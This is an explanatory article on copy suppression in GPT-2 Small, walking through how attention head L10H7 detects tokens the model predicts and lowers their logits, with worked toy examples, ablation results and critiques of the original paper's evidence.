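# Copy suppression: attention heads that lower the score of tokens a language model is about to copy

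## What does it mean for an attention head to suppress a token?

Copy suppression is a mechanism that makes some language models less likely to repeat a word from their input. It works through attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that carry information from one place in a text to another. When a model's earlier layers favour a next word that has already appeared in the text, an attention head in a later layer attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's score.

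McDougall, Conmy and colleagues named the mechanism in *Copy Suppression* (2024), first released as a preprint in 2023. They studied it most closely in one head of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to use a trained network's weights and internal activity to reconstruct the procedure it carries out. GPT-2 Small is useful here largely because it is tiny compared with the models of 2026. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a researcher can examine all 144 heads one at a time. Heads are labeled by layer and position, both counted from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer.

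### Tokens, logits and loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). At every position in the text it outputs one number for each entry in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next token. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

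p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Because the probabilities sum to one, lowering one token's logit raises the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor.

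Most English speakers would finish the prompt "All's fair in love and" with "war". In an invented example with a three-word vocabulary, the scores partway through the network are 4 for "love", 3 for "war" and 1 for "peace". The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. "Love" has the highest probability, perhaps because it has just appeared in the text and words that have appeared once tend to appear again.

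Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Here the next token is "war", which the model gave a probability of 0.26, so the loss is 1.35.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

Between the input tokens and the logits, GPT-2 Small keeps a running list of 768 numbers for each position in the text. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token at that position (with a second vector added to mark the position). Each layer then adds its results to it, first from the attention heads and after that from an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,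 stressed that the stream is nothing more than a sum:

final state = embedding + outputs of all the heads + outputs of all the MLPs

The heads within a layer run in parallel, and each one's output is a separate term in that sum.

The last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final state into logits. It holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of the final state with that token's direction. Because the final state is a sum of the components' outputs, each logit is a sum of contributions from those components. A head raises the logit of "love" if it adds a vector that points along the "love" direction. Suppressing "love" just means adding a vector that points the opposite way, which lowers the logit.

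A component's direct effect is what it adds to the logits in this way, without passing through any later layer. It can also have indirect effects, because later layers take the stream as their input. GPT-2 rescales the final state just before the unembedding by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the contributions add up exactly only if that factor is held fixed.

Researchers can also apply the unembedding early. Multiplying the residual stream after layer 6, say, by the same matrix gives a full set of logits, showing roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens. It is approximate because nothing in the architecture forces intermediate states to use the same directions as the final one, but McDougall and colleagues cite several studies in which intermediate states do look like rough drafts of the final prediction. In the example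 above, the scores of 4, 3 and 1 are the kind the logit lens would give just before a late attention head adds its output.

### What an attention head does

The embedding and the MLPs work on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions. Each head separately determines which earlier tokens to draw from and what to write based on them.

The token that a head draws from is the source token, and the position that receives the result is the destination. For each destination the head computes a score against every position up to and including that one. The score comes from a matrix, usually written W_QK, that combines the two residual stream vectors:

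score(destination, source) = (destination vector) · W_QK · (source vector)

In this calculation, the query comes from the destination and the key comes from the source, hence the initials. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. A head "attends to" a token when that token has a large weight.

A second matrix, W_OV (for output and value), determines what the head writes. The head multiplies each source vector by W_OV, scales the result by the attention weight, and adds up the scaled vectors at the destination.

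Elhage and colleagues called these two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They pointed out that we can study the two separately, because the rest of the head is a linear function once we record the attention weights and hold them fixed. Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table with a row and a column for every token. The column for "love" shows how much the head raises or lowers the score of each possible next token when it attends to "love". The entry in the "love" row of that column is the head's effect on the score of "love" itself. The head copies "love" if this entry is positive and suppresses it if the entry is negative.

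Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, once a head attends to a source token with a given weight, its effect on the logits depends only on that token, not on the destination. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", and that therefore also raised "bay" after "keep … in". Likewise, a suppressing head's OV circuit lowers "love" every time the head attends to "love", whether or not "love" was a likely next word. Only the QK circuit can limit the suppression to cases where it is useful.

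### Removing a component to see what it did

An ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative to measure how the model's predictions change. The simplest replacement is zero, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that this gave noisy results. The paper's explanation is that zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output as a constant. The paper instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts. This keeps what the component always contributes and removes what varies between texts.

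A resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one unrelated text. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) point out in *Copying Before Suppression* that if the unrelated text mentions a name, the ablated head may insert that name, and an apparent improvement may come from the new name competing with the old one. They therefore average over many names.

Researchers commonly measure the result of an ablation by the change in loss or by the KL divergence between the original prediction P and the altered prediction Q:

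KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It reflects any shift in probability among the likely tokens, helpful or harmful, whereas the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next.

### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression by three steps, and their own example is the proverb:

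1. Prior copying. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Attention. A later head, at the position of "and", attends back to the earlier "love". The prediction already sitting in the residual stream triggers this: the query carries "love" as the expected next token, and the key carries "love" as the token that stood there.
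3. Suppression. The head writes a vector that points against the "love" direction of the unembedding, and the logit of "love" falls.

All three steps have to happen. A head that lowered the score of "love" after every mention of the word, regardless of what the earlier layers had predicted, would not meet the definition, because the attention step has to depend on that prediction.

Suppose the head lowers "love" by 2 in the toy example and leaves the other scores alone.

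| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.24 |
| war | 3 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.67 |
| peace | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.09 |

"War" is now the top prediction, although the head didn't change its score, and the loss on "war" drops from 1.35 to 0.41. The probability of "peace" also rose by the same factor of about 2.6. The head only lowers a rival token's score and holds no information that the saying ends in "war". Ablating this imaginary head would restore the earlier prediction, a change with a KL divergence of 0.45.

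If the text had continued with "love", suppression would have raised the loss from 0.35 to 1.41. Cutting its score by 2 lowers the average loss only if "love" is the next word less than about 47% of the time in situations like this one, where the earlier layers gave it 71%. So suppression helps to the extent that the earlier layers copy with too much confidence, which is why it matters for calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right.

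Such cases are common in real text. McDougall and colleagues quote a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where the copied guess for the next word is a second "Adobe" but the actual next word is "passwords". Their central claim is that most of L10H7's effect on GPT-2 Small's training text comes from suppressing copied guesses like this one.

### Why it looks like a fault

Most heads that directly affect the output raise the scores of tokens instead of suppressing them. Elhage and colleagues examined a one-layer model with 12 heads and judged that 10 of them copy to a significant degree. A copying head raises the logit of the token it attends to and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. They based this judgment on the eigenvalues of the OV table, which they regarded as strong evidence of copying but not proof. McDougall and colleagues call a head negative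 if it mainly lowers the model's confidence in particular tokens, and they note that such heads are rare.

Early on, Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with strongly negative OV matrices that mostly attended to the present token, and suggested that these heads might be clearing old information out of the residual stream to make room. This does not explain a head that attends to a word further back and lowers that word's score as the next word.

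The puzzle became sharp in a test called indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang and colleagues built for GPT-2 Small. One prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO for short) and appears once; John is the subject (S) and appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference at the last position:

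logit difference = logit of IO − logit of S

A positive value means the right name has the higher score. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The task is still in use. Dahiya and Blondin track the same quantity through the training of newer models and distinguish it from forced-choice accuracy, which measures only how often the right name scores higher.

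In the last stage of the model's solution, a small group of Name Mover Heads attend from the final position to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues found these heads by replacing each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell when they did this to a head that had been helping, but it rose by a large margin for L10H7 and L11H10.

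Those two heads attended to the names much as the Name Movers did, but wrote in the opposite direction. To check whether this held generally, Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's OV matrix with the sign flipped and measured how often the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers named the pair Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that the heads might help the model "hedge" against high losses when it is wrong.

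The heads do hinder the model slightly on this task, though McDougall and colleagues note that the suppression is too weak to change which name scores highest. The right answer in every sentence is a name that already appears in the text, so a head that lowers the score of whatever the model is about to copy can only do harm. The task therefore doesn't measure how much the head might reduce the loss on a sentence like the one about Adobe.

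## What does head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small do on ordinary text?

The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, have a large effect on the IOI task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, then removed heads from the circuit to measure their effect. With both negative heads removed, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 4.07, higher than the complete model's 3.56. Restoring only L10H7 lowered it to 3.13, and restoring only L11H10 lowered it to 3.27. Either head alone more than halves the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's, which falls from about 59 to about 23 with L10H7.

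The effect occurs even without names or meaningful text. Wang and colleagues also gave the model strings of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy of itself, and measured how far each head's output pointed toward the token that came next in the copy. Most of the heads that raise the right name in IOI also pointed toward the right token here, while the negative heads pointed away from it.

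Neither experiment could test Wang and colleagues' guess that the heads "hedge", because copying is always right in both repeated random strings and IOI sentences. Whether such a head is useful depends on how often copying is wrong in ordinary text.

### Where the head helps most

McDougall and colleagues tested head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages built as an open replication of GPT-2's training data. Training lowered the model's loss on this kind of text, so any benefit from the head should appear there. They mean-ablated the head's effect on the output and measured how much the loss changed for each completion, or next-token prediction.

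The benefit turned out to be very concentrated. The 5% of completions where the head helped most accounted for half of its loss reduction, ten times their share. McDougall and colleagues drew their sample from this group. To decide which of the sampled completions were copy suppression, they turned each of the three steps in their definition into a condition that a program can check:

1. Prior copying. Apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before L10H7 and take the ten most probable next tokens. At least one of them already appears in the text.
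2. Attention. That token is one of the two that L10H7 attends to most.
3. Suppression. The same token is among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowers most.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence about Adobe passwords. Another mentions a tourist area in Beijing and then starts a new sentence with "A university in". The copied guess is "Beijing", but the next word is "Northeastern". The third contains the words "successfully stopped cocaine and", where the copied guess is "cocaine" but the next word is "alcohol".

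The cocaine example has the same form as the proverb about love and war. Writers seldom join a word to itself with "and", so a repeat there is nearly always wrong. The Beijing example is different because "A university in Beijing" would have been a reasonable continuation. Lowering the score of "Beijing" helped only because the writer happened to name another place.

*All's Fair in Love and Love*, a 2023 blog post about the study by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, reports that GPT-2 Small wrongly completes the proverb as "love and love" when L10H7 is ablated. It also reports that L11H10 performs copy suppression on ordinary text, to a lesser extent. The researchers' interactive web page lets readers browse OpenWebText passages and see how much L10H7 matters at each token.

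### How much the 80% figure shows

Of the three conditions, the first is easy to meet. A token ranked tenth may have a probability of only about 1%, and words like "the" appear both in most paragraphs and in many lists of likely next words. The third nearly always holds when the second does, because the head's weights lead it to lower the score of nearly any token it attends to.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from the second condition. In 80% of cases, one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most was a token that the earlier layers were already predicting. Since a passage of web text can contain hundreds of tokens, this is unlikely to be chance. But McDougall and colleagues don't give the same rate for other heads or for randomly chosen completions, which would have shown how much of the 80% is specific to this head and to the cases where it helps. They also don't state how many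 completions they sampled.

The sampling method matters more, because the head improved every completion in the top 5%. The 80% therefore describes L10H7 where it helps predictions most. It doesn't cover the other 95% of completions, including those the head makes worse. To cover those, McDougall and colleagues use a separate ablation that keeps only the copy suppression part of the head and preserves 76.9% of its effect averaged over the whole dataset.

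### Direct and indirect effects on the loss

L10H7 can affect the logits directly, or indirectly through the later components, which are the MLP in layer 10 and the heads and MLP in layer 11.

An ordinary ablation removes both the head's direct path to the logits and its indirect paths through later components. McDougall and colleagues ablated one kind at a time. To ablate the indirect paths, for instance, they gave the later components the head's average output while the final logits still received its real output.

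With nothing ablated, GPT-2 Small's loss on OpenWebText is about 3.03. Ablating head 10.7's direct path raised the loss by 0.0102, more than six times the 0.0016 increase from ablating its indirect paths. Up to half of the indirect effect goes through L11H10, the other negative head.

A loss of 3.03 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 4.8% on average (as a geometric mean), and removing the direct path lowers this probability by about a hundredth of its value. The effect is small, but it is averaged over every position in the text, including the many where there is nothing worth suppressing, and L10H7 is one of 144 heads.

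McDougall and colleagues focus on the direct path because of this result. If most of the head's benefit comes from its direct effect on the logits, then explaining that effect covers most of the benefit without tracing the head's influence through layer 11. This seems right for the benefit, but less clearly so for the head's total influence on the predictions, since a path can change many predictions while leaving the average loss about the same.

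The chart of loss increases also gives KL divergences from the unaltered model for the two kinds of path. They are almost equal, at 0.0030 and 0.0032, although the direct path matters six times as much for the loss. The same two values appear on an appendix chart that compares two sets of indirect paths, so one of the charts may be mislabeled. If the labels are right, the indirect paths change the model's predictions about as much as the direct path does but reduce the loss much less.

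A footnote gives a second value for L10H7's direct effect on the loss, above 0.05, which is about five times the value in the chart. McDougall and colleagues don't explain the difference. It doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of path, but the absolute size of the head's benefit is less certain than a figure like 0.0102 suggests.

### The completions it makes worse

L10H7 produces an average gain of 0.0102, but it harms almost as many completions as it helps. When McDougall and colleagues ablated its direct effect, the changes in loss on individual completions were roughly symmetric around zero. They describe this as surprising.

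A head can lower the average loss even if it raises the loss on many completions. For example, using invented numbers, a head that lowers the loss by 0.12 on half of all completions and raises it by 0.10 on the other half lowers the average loss by 0.01, a small difference between two much larger effects.

Some of this harm is unavoidable, because L10H7 suppresses correct copies along with wrong ones. If the passage about Beijing had continued "A university in Beijing", the head would presumably have lowered the score of the correct token. Names and topics often recur in ordinary articles, so cases like this can't be rare. Every prompt in the IOI task is such a case, because the correct answer is a name that appeared earlier.

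Some of the harm may also come from counting helped and harmed completions, which gives a tiny change in loss the same weight as a serious error. Where L10H7 has nothing to suppress, its output still differs slightly from its average output, so replacing it with the average raises or lowers the loss slightly, more or less at random. This can't be the whole explanation if the changes are symmetric in size as well as in number, because some of the harmful ones are then about as large as the helpful ones.

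Other late heads are also often harmful. On a random sample of OpenWebText, McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, harm most completions but still lower the loss on average, because their helpful effects are larger on average than their harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues had already found that L8H10 is one of four heads that keep the Name Mover Heads from attending to the repeated name in the IOI task. The model scores worse on the task without the signal from these heads. Yet L8H10's direct effect makes most predictions on ordinary text worse. A high share of harmed completions is therefore weak evidence that a head is a fault in the model, whether the head mainly raises scores or, like L10H7, mainly lowers them.

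## How does the head find the predicted token and lower its score?

L10H7 can help or harm a completion, depending on the word that comes next, but it follows the same rule either way. McDougall and colleagues looked for that rule in the head's weights, which are the same for every text. The weights show what the head would do to any token in the vocabulary, including rare ones that might never appear in a sample of web text.

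If a head performs copy suppression, its QK circuit should make it attend to the token that the earlier layers predict, and its OV circuit should lower the score of whichever token it attends to.

### What the head writes

For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues considered an idealized case. The head gives all its attention to one source token, and the vector at that position carries information about that token and nothing else. The head then adds one column of this matrix to the logits:

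W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

The product is evaluated from right to left. The embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector per token. MLP0, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, maps each vector to a new one. L10H7's own matrix, W_OV, transforms these new vectors, and the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the result into logits.

The matrix has one row and one column for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. As in the tables that Elhage and colleagues built, each column shows how attending to one token changes the score of every possible next token, ignoring the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to its vectors.

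A negative entry on the diagonal, where the row and the column stand for the same token, means the head lowers the score of the token it attends to. But "love" becomes less likely only if its score falls further than the scores of its rivals, so McDougall and colleagues measured how low each diagonal entry was compared with the rest of its column.

An invented matrix for the three-word vocabulary of "love", "war" and "peace" shows what they were looking for:

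| Change in the score of | Head attends to "love" | Head attends to "war" | Head attends to "peace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | −4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| war | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| peace | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

All three diagonal entries are negative. In the columns for "love" and "war" the diagonal entry is also the lowest, but attending to "peace" lowers "war" more than it lowers "peace". If the head gives half its attention to "love" and the other half to tokens that have no effect, it adds half of the "love" column to the logits. The score of "love" then falls by 2, as in the proverb example.

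### The effective embedding

Elhage and colleagues built their OV tables from the embedding. McDougall and colleagues instead used the output of the first MLP layer, which they call the effective embedding.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens at the start of the network and to unembed them at the end. The vector that marks a position as holding the word "love" is therefore also the vector that would, at the end, predict "love" as the next word. Representing the token with a different vector early on would avoid this confusion, and the first MLP layer seems to provide one. Wang and colleagues, among others, had already found that later parts of GPT-2 Small often rely more on this layer's output than on the embedding to identify the token at a position.

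McDougall and colleagues also tested whether the model still needs the original embedding after that layer. They subtracted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP added its output, and measured the loss on the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 documents. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

In an ordinary forward pass, the attention heads of layer 0 would mix in information from other tokens. The researchers ablated that attention, so each effective embedding depends on only one token.

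### How many tokens it suppresses

In L10H7's OV matrix, 84.70% of tokens have a diagonal entry among the ten lowest in their column. If the diagonal entries had random ranks, the figure would be about 0.02%. For 98.86% of tokens, the diagonal entry is in the lowest 5% of the column (about 2,500 tokens), compared with 5% by chance.

The 84.70% figure is the stronger evidence that the head singles out the token it attends to. The 98.86% figure shows that the head does so at least roughly for nearly all tokens. Both figures are based on ranks, so they don't show how far a score falls.

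In real text, unlike in the idealized case, the vector at a position in layer 10 also carries information about the surrounding words. To check whether the result still held, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on a sample of OpenWebText and collected every pair of source and destination tokens where L10H7's attention was above 10%. They then computed the direct effect of what the head moved from the source to the destination. In 78.24% of the pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

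The 78.24% and 84.70% figures use the same top-ten threshold but weight tokens differently. The 84.70% gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, however rare, while the 78.24% counts a token each time the head attends to it strongly. The two figures are close, which suggests the matrix is a good guide to what the head writes on real text. The comparison leaves out pairs with less than 10% of the attention, but each of these matters less because the head's effect shrinks in proportion to its attention.

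A different method gives the same result for names as the sign-flipping test that Wang and colleagues ran. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) introduced MAPS, which uses a head's weights to score how well the head implements a relation between tokens, such as mapping a name to itself. MAPS classified all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small as copying names, and both negative heads as a suppressing variant of name copying. The scores from the weights correlated at 0.94 with scores from running the model on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, with attention restricted to the name. These results don't cover the rest of the vocabulary.

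The OV matrix acts only on the attended token, so the head can't distinguish a true statement from a false one. Some earlier work held that heads like L10H7 help models give factual answers by suppressing false statements copied from the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) argues that L10H7 may suppress copies more generally, in which case such heads would also suppress true statements in the prompt. It cites an experiment in which Yu, Merullo and Pavlick strengthened the heads that favor factual answers in another model, Pythia-1.4B, and the share of factual responses never rose above 20%.

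### The words it leaves alone

The least suppressed tokens in the OV matrix are mostly function words. McDougall and colleagues' list includes "of", "the", "to", "in", "a", "that", "their", "this", "for" and "its", along with "nevertheless" and the end-of-text token.

Function words are less typical of the exceptions as a whole. The researchers also drew a random sample of tokens that the head fails to suppress, which includes "plainly", "utterly", "enhance", "obtaining" and "unnamed". They describe many of these as connectives, which seems too broad, but the sample does have almost no nouns.

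The size of the group is unclear. The top-ten threshold leaves about 7,700 tokens as exceptions, but the appendix on function words gives 3,724, with the other 92.59% of the vocabulary suppressed. The appendix doesn't state its threshold, which is presumably looser.

There are two plausible reasons why function words escape suppression. First, McDougall and colleagues report that function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token, so the same output from the head changes their logits less. Second, the head has little to correct, because the earlier layers have no reason to copy function words. An article that mentions Beijing once is likely to mention it again, and the earlier layers may predict it too strongly, but seeing "of" once gives almost no information about whether it will come up again.

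These exceptions probably help the model. Words like "the" recur in nearly every paragraph, so a head that lowered their scores whenever the model predicted them would often be wrong.

### Related forms of a word

The head often lowers the score of a variant of the attended token more than the score of the token itself. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form of the attended token.

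McDougall and colleagues wrote rules to decide which tokens count as related. The rules cover capitalization ("pier" and "Pier"), plurals ("device" and "devices"), and words with a common root ("drive", "driver" and "driving"). They also account for how GPT-2's vocabulary treats spaces. A word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one, and some words are a single token only with the space. Without it, "Berkeley" becomes "Ber" and "keley".

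Their examples from OpenWebText include all of these:

| Passage | Token attended to | Copied guess | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's private prisons … the biggest private | "prisons" | "prison" | a dash |
| SteamVR (formerly known as OpenVR), Valve's alternate | "VR" without a space | "VR" with a space | "reality" |
| Berkeley to offer course … university of | "keley" | "Berkeley" | "California" |
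| Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully | "Wrap" | "wrapping" | "sealing" |

If the 42% refers to the same pairs as the 78.24%, as the wording suggests, then L10H7 lowered the score of the source token most in about 36% of pairs, and that of a related form most in another 38%. So in roughly three quarters of the cases where L10H7 attends strongly to a token, the token it lowers most is some form of the same word.

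The head also suppresses words related to the source token, partly because related words have similar unembedding vectors. When the head suppressed a related token more than the source token, the average cosine similarity between their unembedding vectors was 0.520, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. A vector that points against "prisons" therefore also lowers the score of "prison".

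But similarity alone can't explain why the related form's score falls further. If the head wrote a vector exactly opposite to the unembedding vector of "prisons", the score of "prison" would fall by more only if its own unembedding vector were almost twice as long. The head's output must instead point more directly against the related form. This would make sense for "VR" and "Berkeley", since earlier layers would predict the form with a space before it, as is normal for a word in the middle of a sentence.

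The head's small size may also matter. Each head in GPT-2 Small passes information through a vector of only 64 numbers, so L10H7 can't store a separate instruction for each of the model's 50,257 tokens. It has to apply something closer to a general rule, which treats words with similar vectors similarly.

McDougall and colleagues suggest calling the behavior semantic copy suppression. The word "semantic" is too strong for the evidence, because their rules cover spelling, inflection and shared roots but not meaning. The 90% figure doesn't show whether attending to "prison" also lowers the score of "jail".

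These cases also require a looser definition of copy suppression. In the first passage, the earlier layers predicted "prison", which hadn't appeared in the text in that form. A program that looks only for exact matches would reject this example, so the estimate that 80% of L10H7's most helpful completions are copy suppression may be slightly too low.

### How the head chooses where to attend

Besides an OV circuit that lowers scores, copy suppression needs a QK circuit that finds the predicted word.

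McDougall and colleagues tested this with a second matrix:

W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

Here the query comes from the unembedding W_U. When the earlier layers predict "love", the residual stream at the destination contains a vector that points along the unembedding direction of "love". The researchers used that direction alone to represent the prediction. The key comes from the effective embedding, which represents the token at the source position. The researchers scaled all these vectors to the same length to imitate the normalization that GPT-2 applies before each attention layer.

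Each row of this matrix stands for a predicted token, and each column for a token the head could attend to. The row for "love" lists the attention score each source token would receive if "love" were the prediction. We compare entries within a row because the head's softmax is taken over the source tokens available to one destination. If the head attends to earlier copies of the predicted token, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal.

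For 95.72% of the tokens the model could predict (about 48,000 of 50,257), L10H7 would attend more strongly to the predicted token than to any other token in the vocabulary.

The three-word example shows how the two circuits work together. Suppose the text so far contains "love" and "peace" once each, and the earlier layers predict "love". In an invented QK matrix, the row for "love" gives an attention score of 3 to "love" and 1 to "peace". The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head then adds 0.88 times the "love" column and 0.12 times the "peace" column of the OV matrix to the logits. The logit of "love" falls by about 3.5, and the logits of "war" and "peace" fall by less than 0.2 each.

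### Predicted tokens or repeated tokens?

The 95.72% figure is ambiguous because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Some heads, which Wang and colleagues call Duplicate Token Heads, attend to earlier copies of the token at the current position. This operation is simpler than copy suppression because it doesn't depend on what the model predicts.

In the proverb, at the position of "and", a Duplicate Token Head would look for an earlier "and", while a copy suppression head would look for "love". But GPT-2 uses the same vector for "the next word is love" as for the original embedding of "love". A head that only matched similar vectors might therefore also produce a large diagonal and pass the test without responding to predictions.

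The control replaces the unembedding on the query side with the effective embedding, so that both sides represent a token that is present in the text. McDougall and colleagues found that this moves the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row from first to between 64th and 79th, depending on which version of the embedding they used. If L10H7 were matching identical tokens, the diagonal entries should still rank highest.

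A rank of 64 or 79 out of 50,257 is very high, so L10H7 has some preference for repeats of the current token. In most texts, though, a token the model predicts would rank above a repeat.

L3H0, a Duplicate Token Head in layer 3, shows the opposite pattern. Its median rank is 2 with embeddings on both sides and about 1,900 with the unembedding as the query, so the test distinguishes the two kinds of head. The Name Mover Heads do badly on every version, with a best median rank of 561. They also attend to names, but not by matching them to the predicted token in this way.

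The same experiment supports using the effective embedding. With the unembedding still as the query but the original embedding as the key, L10H7's median rank worsened from 1 to 166. The head recognizes a source token mainly from the first MLP layer's output for that token.

### What the key leaves out

In real text, the head computes its key from a vector that ten layers have added to, and the effective embedding is only one part of that vector. To measure how much the other parts matter, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of completions where L10H7 helped most and, in each, the two tokens that received the most attention, ignoring the marker at the start of the text. They then projected the head's key input for those tokens onto the effective embedding, which keeps only the part of the vector that points in that direction.

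Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before the change. The change lowered it by a median of 0.09, and by 0.19 or more for a quarter of the tokens. That is a large drop, given that the same direction put the right token at the top of the row for nearly the whole vocabulary.

The researchers then tried a fuller representation of the source token. They ran the model with all attention switched off except to the current token and to the marker at the start of the text, so all the layers before L10H7 could process the token without information from the words around it. Projecting the key onto the resulting vector, which they call the context-free residual state, gave a median change of −0.06.

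So the later layers add information about the token that the head uses and the effective embedding lacks. The remaining −0.06 suggests that the surrounding text also affects the key, though the experiment doesn't show how. That text could, for example, help the head choose between two occurrences of the same word.

A source token can rank first in a row by a small margin and still lose most of the attention to the many other tokens in a long passage. The 95.72% figure measures only which token the head prefers. The projection experiments show that the preference from these two directions alone is often too weak to produce the attention seen in real text.

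### The unexplained part of the query

The query is harder to explain. McDougall and colleagues repeated the projection on the query side, for the same kind of completions. For each of the two most attended tokens, they kept only the part of the query's input that points along that token's unembedding direction. Attention dropped sharply in many cases, though it should have stayed about the same if L10H7 did nothing except look for predicted tokens by their unembeddings.

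Some of the information that guides the head must therefore lie in the component perpendicular to the unembedding direction. This component doesn't affect the predicted token's own logit, so it doesn't change how strongly that token appears to be predicted under the logit lens. The researchers write that they are "not sure what this perpendicular component represents."

They could say more about where it comes from, using the IOI task. An attention score is linear in the query, so it splits into a sum of contributions from every earlier head and MLP layer, in the same way that a logit does. They applied this to the difference between two scores, the one for the name that appears once and the one for the first mention of the repeated name:

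difference = (query) · W_QK · (key of "Mary" − key of "John")

The largest contributions to L10H7's attention to "Mary" came from two Name Mover Heads, L9H6 and L9H9, on the query side, and from the first MLP layer on the key side. This fits the account of copy suppression well, since the Name Movers write the prediction "Mary" and L10H7 uses what they write to attend to "Mary".

The researchers then split each Name Mover's output into the part along the unembedding direction of "Mary" and the part perpendicular to it. For both heads, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more.

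The unembedding still matters. Another experiment added increasing amounts of L9H9's output to the queries of the negative heads. Attention to the correct name rose with the amount added, whether that was the full output, only the part along the name's unembedding, or only the perpendicular part. The information in the perpendicular part also matters for self-repair, where later heads offset the loss of the Name Movers.

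L10H7 might also attend to some tokens for a reason unrelated to prediction. McDougall and colleagues tested for this by running two versions of the query experiment on each token, one that kept only the unembedding part and one that kept only the perpendicular part. If the head did this, some tokens should lose most of their attention in the first version and keep nearly all of it in the second. Few did, and the two losses rose and fell together across tokens.

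The correlation by itself is not strong evidence. A token with half of the head's attention can lose far more than a token with a twentieth of it, whatever the researchers remove, so some correlation would appear anyway. It is more convincing that few tokens depend on the perpendicular part alone. But that result covers only the 5% of completions where the head helps most, and a second function would be more likely to show up in the others.

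Related word forms may account for some of the missing information. Suppose the earlier layers predict "prison" and the head has to find "prisons" in the text. The residual stream then points along the unembedding of "prison". Much of that vector is perpendicular to the unembedding of "prisons", so keeping only the direction of "prisons" would discard that part. Related word forms can't fully explain the missing information in the IOI task, where the predicted name and the name in the text are normally the same token. An ablation that computes the head's attention from unembedding directions alone also fails to reproduce much of its behavior on ordinary text.

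### Later attempts to read the query

Since 2023, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activity without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. Researchers then interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

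Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 Small and found copy suppression among the families of features. The result supports the OV side of the account, since their method describes what a layer's heads write and doesn't assume suppression. It doesn't help explain the query, and they list the QK circuits among the parts of the model they leave unexplained.

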